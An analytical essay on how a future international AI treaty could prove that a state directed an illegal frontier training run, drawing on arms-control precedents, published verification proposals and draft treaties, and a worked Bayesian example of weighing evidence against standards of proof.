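Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, ran the Pakistani state laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, he and a group of foreign businessmen sold Iran, North Korea and Libya centrifuge technology for enriching uranium. They did much of the work through ordinary companies. A Malaysian engineering firm made centrifuge parts for a Dubai trading business connected with the network, and later said it had not known what the parts were for.

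In October 2003 Germany and Italy had a ship called the *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Libya soon gave up its weapons programme and let the IAEA examine what it had bought. The evidence against Libya was thorough, partly because it had confessed, and in March 2004 the IAEA's Board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement.

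No international body made a similar finding about Pakistan's government. On 4 February 2004 Khan said on Pakistani television that no government official had authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and refused to let foreign investigators question him. Pakistan answered some written questions, and in 2005 it gave the IAEA old centrifuge parts to compare with uranium traces found in Iran. The parts helped confirm that much of the contamination had arrived on imported equipment, but they could not show who in Pakistan had approved the exports.

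Pakistan maintained that Khan had acted out of greed and abused unusual freedom from oversight. His laboratory did have that freedom, which successive governments had allowed because they wanted a bomb quickly. Sceptics answered that the army guarded the laboratory and that heavy equipment could hardly have left the country without soldiers noticing. In 2008 Khan changed his story, telling journalists that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, which Pakistan denied. Khan was by then trying to end his house arrest and had an obvious motive to blame others.

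Like the reasoning in *Corfu Channel*, the sceptics' argument can support a finding that the state knew, but not that it gave orders. The fact that guards watched crates leave might show that the army knew about the sales, but not that it had ordered them. A better argument might have been that Khan, as head of a state laboratory, was using his official position, since a state can be responsible for officials who exceed their authority. Pakistan would have replied that he was running a private business on the side.

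Nobody had to decide whether Pakistan's government was responsible for the nuclear exports. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on helping others obtain nuclear weapons did not bind it, and the IAEA had no mandate to rule on its exports. The United States also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and publicly accepted Musharraf's assurances. In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws against private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction. A government in Pakistan's position would now find it harder to escape blame by saying that a businessman had acted alone, because it would still have to explain what it had done to stop him.

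### North Korea's front companies

Of these bodies, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea came closest to tracing a company back to a state. The Security Council created it in 2009 to report on how well governments were enforcing sanctions. It had eight experts, including one from each permanent member of the Council. They could not investigate inside North Korea and could only ask other governments, banks and companies for records. Under the Council's guidance for such panels, they were to rely where possible on verified documents and their own observations, and to give the people they named a chance to reply.

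The panel's work on Glocom, a supplier of military radios that advertised an address in Kuala Lumpur, shows how it connected a company to a state. In 2016 a government intercepted 45 boxes of radio equipment labelled Glocom on their way to Eritrea. The panel could not find a company registered under that name in Malaysia, but it found two others that acted for Glocom. Bank accounts, invoices and suppliers linked Glocom to the Pyongyang branch of Pan Systems. The panel concluded in 2017 that the branch's director reported to a department of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

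A director who reports to an intelligence agency is much better evidence of state direction than a minority shareholding, and would be in an AI case too. But North Korea permits very little private business abroad, so the panel did not have to seriously consider whether Glocom was pursuing its own commercial plans. An AI developer with outside investors and a large market could plausibly claim that it was acting for commercial reasons. The panel was also enforcing sanctions, which can cover a front company without a ruling that the state broke international law through it.

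North Korea rejects the sanctions themselves and therefore everything the panel did. Russia and China had narrower complaints, including leaks and too much reliance on information from Western governments. The panel's defenders pointed out that it included Russian and Chinese experts and published many of the replies it received. But their membership also caused problems. China blocked the publication of one report in 2011, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to change another.

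On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia said that the experts had stopped being objective and that it wanted an end date for the sanctions. Other governments thought it wanted to stop the panel from examining North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Days before the panel's mandate expired at the end of April, the monitors reported that debris from a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon. They could not independently establish who had launched it or from where.

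Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the work. Its first two reports, in 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and its cyber operations. No state can close the new team with a veto. But it has no UN mandate, and all eleven members are critics of North Korea, so a sceptical government can dismiss its reports more easily than those of a panel with Russian and Chinese members.

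### Standards, votes and acceptance

| Body and case | Standard of proof | Access to evidence | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW team, Syria | Reasonable grounds to believe | Voluntary cooperation; no entry to Syria before 2025 | Investigators on the facts; member states on the consequences | Six attacks attributed to Syrian forces and one to Islamic State; Syria lost its vote |
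| ICAO Council, MH17 | No set standard; now in dispute before the ICJ | Mostly the applicants' evidence after Russia withdrew | States, by secret ballot | Breach by Russia; decision suspended during the appeal |
| IAEA Board, Iran | No set standard; the agency's inability to verify can be enough | Inspection rights, which Iran restricted | States, by majority vote | Non-compliance; Iran later suspended cooperation |
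| IAEA, Khan network | None applied to Pakistan | Written answers and centrifuge parts, but no interview with Khan | Nobody, as regards Pakistan | Finding against Libya only |
| UN panel, North Korea | Verified documents and observation where possible | Requests to governments and companies; no entry to North Korea | Eight experts; Security Council members on sanctions | Front companies exposed; a Russian veto ended the panel |

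The lower standard probably made the Syrian findings possible. The team worked for years without access to the country and had to infer who had given orders, so it would have struggled to call its evidence fully conclusive. But the European Court used a more demanding standard for MH17 and still found against Russia, because its view of Russian control over the area meant it did not have to settle the hardest question of fact. The IAEA could act against Iran without proving a secret order because the state itself had a duty to declare nuclear material. In both cases, what the accuser had to prove mattered at least as much as the standard of proof.

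A lower standard of proof would not have made it easier to hold Pakistan responsible, because no body had the authority to apply one. Khan's case is also the most similar to that of a private AI developer, because he was a supplier who claimed to have acted alone and Pakistan's government controlled access to him.

Syria under Assad, Russia, Iran and North Korea all rejected the findings against them. Libya accepted the finding against it, but had already decided to give up its weapons. The findings were still useful because their main audience was other governments. The OPCW reports gave member states a basis for suspending Syria's vote, and the sanctions panel told banks and port officials which companies to watch.

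Vetoes did most of their damage by preventing findings. Russia twice used its veto to shut down a body that was investigating it or an ally, but it could not do this at the OPCW, ICAO or the IAEA, where it has no veto. Majority voting avoids this problem, but an accused state can easily reply that its rivals simply outvoted it. That reply is weakest against the OPCW team, which publishes its findings before any diplomat votes. It is harder to dismiss when states decide the facts themselves by secret ballot, as they did over MH17, because outsiders cannot tell whether a member was persuaded by the evidence or was supporting an ally.

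## Rules an AI treaty could write on proof and access to evidence

Governments that negotiate an AI treaty can settle many questions of proof before anyone makes an accusation. Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, special rules that states have agreed override the general rules on state responsibility. A treaty can therefore set its own test for attribution, standard of proof and penalties for withholding evidence. Most published proposals focus on detecting illegal training runs and contain little about how to prove who ordered one.

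### What inspections and interviews would prove

Verification means checking whether states are complying with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes simple methods that could start at once, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. In a method called compute accounting, the operator keeps a record of what the chips do, and inspectors check it, for example by re-running samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, too little is left for a run that breaks the agreement.

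Accounting for how chips were used can require great precision. One detailed draft treaty caps runs at 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and works at 40 per cent of that speed, a run at the cap takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or about 3 per cent of the total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for roughly 97 per cent of the chips' time to rule out a breach.

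In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification, so that one layer may catch cheating that another misses. Three layers use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. Much of the hardware still needs development. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

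All the hardware methods concern the training run. A chip's log may show which engineer's account started a job, but not who wanted it done. Scher and Thiergart had little reason to address this, because they assume that governments will be involved in the major AI projects.

Only the methods that rely on people could show who gave the order. Baker and colleagues list officials who "deliberate on, order, or coordinate the violation" among the people who would know about it. But far fewer people know about an order than about a training run. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice something odd. Perhaps only a deputy minister, a chief executive and a couple of aides would know of a secret instruction.

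The details of a whistleblowing scheme therefore matter. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send staff to a building secured by the inspectors, for visits of equal length so that nobody can tell who talked. To learn about orders, the inspectors would also need visits from the officials who license and fund developers, and governments would like that much less. Baker and colleagues also propose limiting interviews to an agreed list of topics, to protect trade secrets. Unless the list includes who asked for the run and who approved it, this limit would also hide any role the ministry played.

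The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has a similar weakness. It would let a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. A researcher is unlikely to accuse a ministry while one of its officials is in the room. Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral locations and guarantees of safety, which would work better.

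### Different standards for different decisions

A treaty could state how much proof each decision needs, and ask for less before an inspection than before a finding of breach. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court does this for individuals. Judges may issue an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, need substantial grounds to send the case to trial, and can convict only if they are convinced beyond reasonable doubt. An AI treaty could use a scale like this one:

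| Decision | Standard of proof | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the government to explain | A specific and credible report | A few days of officials' time |
| Inspect a site and interview staff | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Disruption and some exposure of secrets |
| Pause the training run | Reasonable grounds to believe that it exceeds the cap | Expensive, but reversible |
| Find that the run exceeded the cap | Balance of probabilities | Loss of the model and damage to the developer |
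| Find that the state directed it | Clear and convincing evidence | Sanctions, and perhaps the end of the treaty |

The accuser gains most from the lower steps, because it can obtain evidence before it has to prove anything. The accused government gains from the last step, though the standard there, clear and convincing evidence, is still easier to meet than the fully conclusive evidence that the ICJ might require. Diplomats on the council may vote for their allies regardless of the standard, so the council should give written reasons for each decision.

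Baker and colleagues also propose a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification. The last step, which is more doubtful, would let states impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability, so that no state profits from a series of partly proved violations. This might deter cheating, but it would also punish some innocent governments for unproved accusations.

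Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft uses different terms for the evidence needed for different decisions, but does not define them. "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities is enough for an inspection, and "credible evidence" is enough for "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. At the step between these two, the governing council can determine that a state broke the agreement without meeting any stated standard of proof.

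The draft describes force as a last resort and requires the council to review its use afterwards. But a government could still argue that the same information that justified an inspection also justifies an air strike. The treaty should explicitly require much stronger proof for force than for an inspection.

A low standard for inspections is also of little use if the accused state can block them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must approve every inspection, so each could veto an inspection of its own data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 members that approves inspections by majority vote. Both versions let the inspected state reject individual inspectors.

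Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. This is better for an accuser than a rule requiring a vote to approve the inspection. But no member has ever requested such an inspection, probably because governments fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing and retaliation if they find something.

### Declaring owners, money and instructions

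Governments could declare their links to developers before any dispute begins. The closest precedent is the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997 to help it find undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts the protocol must declare certain research that is "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. For some sensitive research without such a link, the state only has to make every reasonable effort to identify who is doing the work.

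An AI treaty could require each party to declare every shareholding, grant, loan, instruction or supply of computing through which a public body supported or directed a large training run. The website draft already requires governments to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, with the training code and an estimate of the computing each will use. It does not require them to state who owns the developer, who is paying for the run or whether an official requested it. Adding this information to the reports would take little extra work.

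A government that had secretly ordered an illegal training run would leave the order out of its declaration. But an incomplete declaration would itself be a breach, and much easier to prove than the order. If the accuser found an undeclared ministry grant in bank records, it could prove that breach without showing that the grant came with an order. Honest governments would benefit too, because they could answer accusations with a dated record.

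States often neglect reporting duties. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to report their subsidies, but many report late or not at all. Two features of its rules are worth copying. Reporting a subsidy does not count as admitting that it is illegal, and a member may report another member's subsidies if the other has not done so. In 2011 the United States did this for nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones.

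The United States would have trouble meeting a duty to disclose owners. Its Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to tell the Treasury about anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of them or substantially controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. If American negotiators asked China for complete ownership records, they would have to offer records that their own government had stopped collecting. Both countries would also want to file some declarations confidentially, because the supply of computing to an intelligence agency is secret.

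### Presuming direction from ownership

A treaty could go further and presume that a state directed a developer if the state held at least a set share of the company. The state would then have to prove that it had not. The clause might read: "A Party that holds half or more of the votes in a developer is presumed to have directed its training runs, unless the Party shows otherwise."

US law contains several thresholds of this kind, although none of them determines whether a state has broken international law. The Treasury's sanctions office treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons together own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. The rule counts only ownership, so a sanctioned person who runs a company with 40 per cent of the shares does not trigger it. In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a 50 per cent test for its export blacklists, but it suspended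 the test that November for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The test is due to apply again from 10 November 2026 unless the department extends the suspension.

The Energy Department's 2024 guidance on battery suppliers set a lower threshold. It treated a company as controlled by a foreign government if that government held, in total, at least 25 per cent of the company's board seats, votes or equity. The guidance had much of its effect through the electric car tax credit, which ended for cars bought after September 2025. A law passed in July 2025 sets the threshold for clean energy tax credits at 25 per cent for a single shareholder linked to China or another listed country, and 40 per cent for several such shareholders together.

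These rules protect American money and technology from a risk, so their drafters could accept many false alarms. A company that wrongly fails the test loses a tax credit or a supplier, but the same mistake under an AI treaty would mean finding that a government had secretly violated the treaty when it had not.

The thresholds would also miss the most important developers. The highest state stake that WireScreen calculated among five Chinese developers was 18.1 per cent, at Moonshot, and the US government's stake in Intel is about 10 per cent. A government near the threshold could sell a few shares, or exert influence through loans and contracts instead. The result would also depend on whether the treaty counted votes or capital, which differed widely in the earlier provincial fund example.

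A presumption of state direction would be more accurate if it were based on specific powers. It could apply when a public body can approve or veto individual training runs, appoints the person who does, or supplies most of the computing for the run. These facts help show whether the state could have stopped the run. The treaty should also specify how a government can rebut the presumption, because proving that no official ever gave an order is close to impossible. The government could rebut it by handing over the complete approval file, making the responsible officials available for questioning and showing that it acted against the developer once it knew.

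Scher and colleagues use a presumption about purpose, under which unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accuser therefore does not have to prove what the developer intended, but the presumption does not settle whether the developer or its government made the decision.

### Consequences for silence

Judges at the ICJ have been reluctant to draw adverse inferences, but a treaty can specify when its own decision-makers should draw them. Under WTO rules for certain subsidy disputes, a panel should do so when a party does not cooperate in gathering information. An AI treaty could allow a panel to presume that a specified document supports the allegation it concerns if a government withholds the document for 14 days and offers no protected way to examine it.

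Baker and colleagues mention that a treaty could either presume that a refusal to provide evidence indicates a real violation or make the refusal itself a violation. The second approach, which the European Court of Human Rights took with Russia over MH17, is safer because it doesn't require guessing what the withheld evidence contained. Repeated refusals could lead to more inspections or a pause in the state's largest training runs.

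Some data centres will also hold military work, so the treaty needs to let a state refuse part of a request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may cover sensitive displays, log off computers and remove unrelated papers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

Both MIRI treaty drafts give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Neither sets a penalty for missing a deadline. The accuser can ask the council for help, but in one draft the council's only two members are the United States and China, so in a dispute between them the accuser would be asking the accused for help.

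### Confidential intelligence

Both drafts create an office to receive intelligence from governments and tips from whistleblowers, including public officials, and both promise whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. But the version by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a clerk in a Chinese ministry or an American intelligence agency reported a secret order, the accused government would get the report. Under the draft, the clerk's identity should stay protected, but if only four people knew about the order, the content of the report could reveal the source.

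A safer channel would give the material to a small group of vetted staff and keep it from the government it concerns. But the accused government cannot answer evidence it has not seen. British immigration courts have dealt with this problem since 1997 by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the person excluded from seeing it. Once they have seen the evidence, they normally cannot discuss it with that person. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that this procedure was unfair to detainees when the case disclosed to them consisted of general assertions and the decision rested solely or decisively on secret evidence.

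An AI treaty could adopt that limit. Secret material could justify an inspection, but a panel could not base a finding of state direction solely or decisively on material that the accused government had no real chance to answer. The rule would reduce the damage from another source like Curveball, but countries with large intelligence services would lose some of their advantage, and some true accusations would fail.

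False tips will come from inside companies as well, particularly if informants are rewarded. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone independently confirms the allegation. That is sensible for tips about an undeclared data centre, which inspectors can visit. But a private conversation may be hard to confirm, so a truthful witness to one might never be paid.

### Experts, votes and courts

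Experts could decide the facts before any diplomat votes, as the OPCW's investigators do. The treaty could provide that a panel's findings stand unless the council rejects them by a three-quarters majority. The WTO has gone further since 1995 by letting members block the adoption of a panel report only by consensus, which would have to include the winning side. Such a rule would help small states and any unpopular government facing a hostile majority. The United States and China might not join, because they would lose the veto that the draft by Scher and colleagues gives them.

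Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests a jointly trusted panel for sensitive technical tests, which would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. The same practice would suit findings about state direction. If the panel said it was confident that a training run took place but much less sure that a ministry directed it, governments would find it harder to treat the two conclusions as one.

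States can also disable a panel by blocking appointments to it. The United States did this to the WTO's Appellate Body, which in December 2019 was left with too few members to hear new appeals. An AI treaty could require that overdue vacancies be filled by lot from a list agreed in advance.

A clause letting either side take a dispute to the ICJ would give the accused state an independent hearing and the accuser a binding judgment. The United States and China both rejected such a clause when they joined the Genocide Convention, each entering a reservation to the article that lets other parties sue. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a weaker option. Its executive council or its conference of member states can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. An opinion could settle what "direction" means in the treaty but would not bind the parties.

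Courts and careful investigators work slowly. The OPCW's report on Kafr Zeita, for example, took 21 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends letting a state leave an AI agreement on four months' notice, based on how quickly a company can build a large data centre. An accused government could then leave long before the panel reported. Both MIRI drafts require 12 months' notice, which helps but may still be too short. The treaty should let the panel finish cases about anything that happened before the withdrawal took effect.

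Neither the website draft nor its annotations contain a rule on attribution, a duty to disclose owners, a defined standard of proof or a right to go to court. The drafters acknowledge in the annotations that they are not well versed in international law, and they expected experts to revise the text. Negotiators who started from the draft would still have to write nearly all the rules on proving state direction.

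### Making the state answer for every developer

Negotiators could avoid most of this work by making each state responsible for every training run in its jurisdiction, whoever ordered it. The accuser would have to prove only that the run took place there and exceeded the cap. Inspections and computing records are well suited to proving both.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, which need authorisation and continuing supervision. In January 2018 an American company, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites from India after the US regulator had refused permission. The regulator later obtained a $900,000 settlement. On the usual reading of Article VI, the United States was answerable to other countries for the launch even though it had tried to prevent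 it, so they did not need to prove that an official had secretly approved it.

The law on deep-sea mining is less strict. Private companies may explore the international seabed if a state sponsors them. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said in an advisory opinion that a sponsor must adopt suitable laws and enforce them, with more care for riskier activities. A sponsor that has done this is not liable if the company still breaks the rules. The judges applied the same duties in principle to rich and poor countries, partly so that companies would not seek out lax sponsors. The same concern would arise if AI developers looked for lenient countries in which to build data centres.

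Under a duty of care, the accuser must still show that the state did too little. The treaty can make this easier by listing the steps that would be enough. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on cyber and influence operations that use AI, proposes that states meet their duties by regulating the companies that supply computing. Cloud providers would identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and sometimes cut off access. A panel could check, without reading a minister's correspondence, whether a government had required and enforced these steps.

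The drafts by MIRI's researchers come close to this approach. Scher and colleagues have each state promise that it "prohibits and prevents" dangerous development within its borders and jurisdiction, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a ban on permitting others there to work towards superintelligence. The drafts are less clear on whether a state that tried hard and failed would be in breach. "Prevents" sounds like a promise of success, but the ICJ's *Bosnia* judgment read the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all reasonably available means, and a government would ask for the same reading here. If the drafters want the stricter rule, they should write that a run above the cap is a breach by the state in whose jurisdiction it takes place, whoever conducted it.

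Strict responsibility also has drawbacks. It would fall mainly on the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, and it could punish a government for a crime it had honestly tried to stop. A government might respond by watching its AI researchers far more closely than the treaty requires. The burden would also depend on the cap. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals to regulate models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed used above, eight chips could reach the lowest threshold in less than four days, so under that cap a state would have to answer for almost any university laboratory.

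It can also be hard to tell which state has jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and they want each state to be responsible for the part on its territory. Daley points out that a developer could also split a run among several firms or countries, and each part might then fall below the cap. The treaty would need a rule for adding the parts together, and could make both the country with the chips and the developer's home country responsible for the total.

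The strict rule is still the better starting point, provided that its first consequences are mild. A state whose developer broke the cap would have to stop the run, secure or delete the model, punish those responsible and let inspectors confirm these steps. The website draft already requires a government that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it. Heavier measures, such as losing access to chips, would require proof that the state directed the run or shielded the developer afterwards. The accuser would still have an incentive to look for evidence that the state ordered the run, but the treaty would not fail if nobody found any.

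### False accusations and missed breaches

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept about whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, and neither, as Daley recounts, came from a seismologist. The two governments did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

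A standard of proof involves the same kind of choice. Suppose that wrongly blaming a state does harm F, that failing to blame a guilty one does harm M, and that the panel puts the probability of state direction at p. A finding does less harm on average than no finding when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a false finding and a missed breach are equally harmful, the panel should make the finding whenever the probability that the allegation is true exceeds 50 per cent. If a false finding is four times as harmful, the probability must exceed 80 per cent. If an unnecessary inspection does a ninth of the harm of a missed breach, a probability above 10 per cent is enough to justify the inspection. Nobody can measure these harms accurately, but because they differ between decisions, one standard of proof cannot suit every decision.

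M is only the harm that a finding would prevent, so even people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should not treat M as practically infinite or accept a finding on any suspicion. Inspectors could prevent a great deal of harm by stopping a dangerous run, and they can do that without knowing who ordered it. Blaming a ministry afterwards prevents much less, mainly by deterring the next attempt. F is also enormous if the accusation leads to a military strike on a nuclear power.

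A false finding could also weaken the treaty directly. Finke assumes that states will not be able to switch off each other's chips, and that fear of damage to their reputation will be their main reason to comply. A government that has lost its reputation over something it did not do has less reason to keep to the cap. Missed breaches also weaken the treaty, because a government that believes its rival is getting away with cheating will not keep to the cap for long.

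More monitoring would reduce both errors, but only up to a point. Daley argues that data that reveal cheating can also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its military work happens. States that fear such leaks will restrict access, which leaves more doubt and leads their rivals to demand more access. Questions about ministers and their orders would be even more intrusive, so states would more readily sign a treaty that seldom needed the answers.

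## A worked case tested against each standard of proof

Suppose inspectors have proved that the developer from the opening example trained a model above the treaty's cap. The developer's government denies any part in the decision, and a panel has to decide whether the state directed the training run. The accuser has five pieces of evidence, none conclusive. Some legal scholars would combine them by calculation. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has data on how often governments secretly order companies to break treaties.

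### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation starts from the estimated probability of state direction before the panel looked at the five items, assumed here to be 20 per cent. The odds are the probability that the state gave the order divided by the probability that it did not, which gives 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

A likelihood ratio measures how much likelier a piece of evidence is if the state gave the order than if it did not. Suppose a ministry would allocate scarce chips to the developer in 60 of every 100 cases in which it had ordered the run, and in 20 of every 100 in which it had not. The ratio is 60 / 20 = 3. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless, and a ratio below 1 favours the government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for updating the odds, a form of Bayes' theorem:

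new odds = likelihood ratio × starting odds.

The chip allocation alone raises the odds of state direction from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or 43 per cent. State direction is still less likely than not, even though a ministry that had given the order would probably have allocated the chips. People often confuse these two probabilities. *A Systematic Account of Probabilistic Fallacies in Legal Fact-Finding* (Dahlman, 2024) lists this mistake among twelve fallacies, many of which Dahlman found openly stated in Swedish verdicts.

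The conversion works only because "the state gave the order" and "it did not" cover every possibility. If the accuser compared an order only with the pursuit of profit, the odds would leave out the possibility that a founder acted on a guess about what the government wanted. The figure of 20 in 100 therefore has to be an average over all the explanations in which the state gave no order, weighted by how probable each one is.

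### Adding up the evidence

| Evidence | Why an innocent state might show it too | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| State veto over the developer's major decisions | Many vetoes go unused | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| New state funding just before the run | Investors like large projects | 1.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Scarce chips allocated by a ministry | The ministry may favour the whole industry | 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
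| Leaked minutes recording an instruction | The note-taker may have misunderstood a remark | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Refusal of an inspection | The site may hold military work | 1.5 | 13.5 | 93% |

The five ratios multiply to 54, and 54 × 0.25 gives odds of 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. The minutes are the strongest single item, and alone they would raise the probability only from 20 to 50 per cent.

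### Two corrections

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are conditionally independent. This means that learning about one item must not change the probability of another, whether the panel assumes that the state gave the order or that it did not.

Courts have made serious mistakes by overlooking this. In 1964 the police in Los Angeles suspected a couple named Collins of robbery because they matched a witness's description. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply made-up frequencies for a beard, a moustache, a ponytail and other features, which gave odds of one in 12 million that a random couple would match. Multiplying them was valid only if the features were independent, and men with beards often have moustaches. The jury convicted, but California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, citing "inadequate proof of the statistical independence of the six factors" (quoted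 in Significance).

The funding and the chips may overlap in the same way. If both came from one national programme to support AI companies, a developer in the programme would probably receive both, whether or not anyone ordered the run. The funding would then add almost nothing once the panel knew about the chips. Without the funding, the product is 36, the odds are 9 and the probability is 90 per cent. The correction is small because the funding was weak evidence.

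The second correction allows for the possibility that the minutes are forged. Suppose genuine minutes like these would leak in 4 of every 100 cases in which the state gave an order and in 1 of every 100 in which it did not, which gives the original ratio of 4. Suppose also that a forger would produce similar minutes in another 5 of every 100 cases, whether or not the state gave an order. Such minutes would then appear in 9 of every 100 cases with an order and 6 of every 100 without one, so the ratio falls to 1.5. With both corrections, the product is 2 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 13.5, the odds are about 3.4 and the probability is 77 per cent.

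Clearer wording in the minutes would hardly help. Even if genuine minutes were a hundred times more likely with an order than without one, the same risk of forgery would cut their likelihood ratio to about 1.8. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, makes the related point that doubt about reports reduces the value of one very strong item of evidence much more than that of several weaker, independent items. An accuser with a leaked order should therefore try to authenticate it before looking for a more explicit one.

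### The results against each standard

Courts attach no percentages to their standards of proof, but some scholars do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions figures of more than 50 per cent for the balance of probabilities, 75 to 80 per cent for clear and convincing evidence and 95 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The last row of the table uses the 95 per cent figure because Marko Milanovic, writing in EJIL: Talk!, sees no practical difference between the ICJ's standard and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

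| Standard | Scholars' rough figure | All five items: 93% | Funding dropped: 90% | Minutes also doubted: 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | None agreed | Met | Met | Probably met |
| Balance of probabilities | Over 50% | Met | Met | Met |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75–80% | Met | Met | Borderline |
| Fully conclusive evidence | 95% | Not met | Not met | Not met |

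Judges at the ICJ would want to know what the other 7 per cent consists of. If most of it is one coherent story, such as a founder who expected a reward for beating a foreign competitor, they could reject the claim even at 97 per cent, so 93 per cent is not a near miss. Gardiner, a philosopher cited in the encyclopedia, argues that a standard of proof requires ruling out every relevant way of being wrong, and that an improbable error can still be relevant. The ICJ's reasoning about inferences is closer to this account than to any percentage.

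To get from 77 to 95 per cent, the accuser would need one more independent piece of evidence that is about 5.6 times as likely if the state gave an order than if it didn't. An authenticated recording of the instruction would probably be enough, but another state shareholding would not.

All these figures also assume that the breach is certain. If the inspectors were only 80 per cent sure that the run exceeded the cap, the probability that the developer broke the cap and that the state directed it would be 0.80 × 0.77, or about 62 per cent. Two claims can pass the balance of probabilities separately but fail it together, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Lazic (2026) replies in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* that the law requires only that each claim meet the standard, so there is no reason to multiply them. This may describe what courts do, but a government facing sanctions has good reason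 to care about the chance that both claims are true.

### The same case under two different treaties

Suppose the treaty presumes state direction whenever the state holds at least half of a developer's votes, and investigators trace 55 per cent of the votes to a state fund. The accuser could then leave out the doubtful minutes. The veto, the chips and the refused inspection give odds of 2.25 to 1 that the state directed the run, a probability of 69 per cent, which falls short of clear and convincing evidence. But the presumption means the government loses unless it shows that it did not direct the run. If the balance of probabilities applies to its answer, it needs evidence more than 2.25 times as likely without an order as with one. A complete approval file in which officials told the developer to stay below the cap might be enough.

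If the veto comes from the 55 per cent stake, the panel should not add a separate ratio for the stake. Dahlman calls doing so double counting.

The presumption is more troubling when the evidence is weak. If the veto is the only evidence, the probability of state direction is 33 per cent. A panel that weighed all the evidence would conclude that the government probably did not direct the company, so the government would rebut the presumption without saying anything. But if the clause requires the government to produce its own evidence, the government would lose if it stayed silent, even though the probability is only 33 per cent. Negotiators should state in the clause which rule applies.

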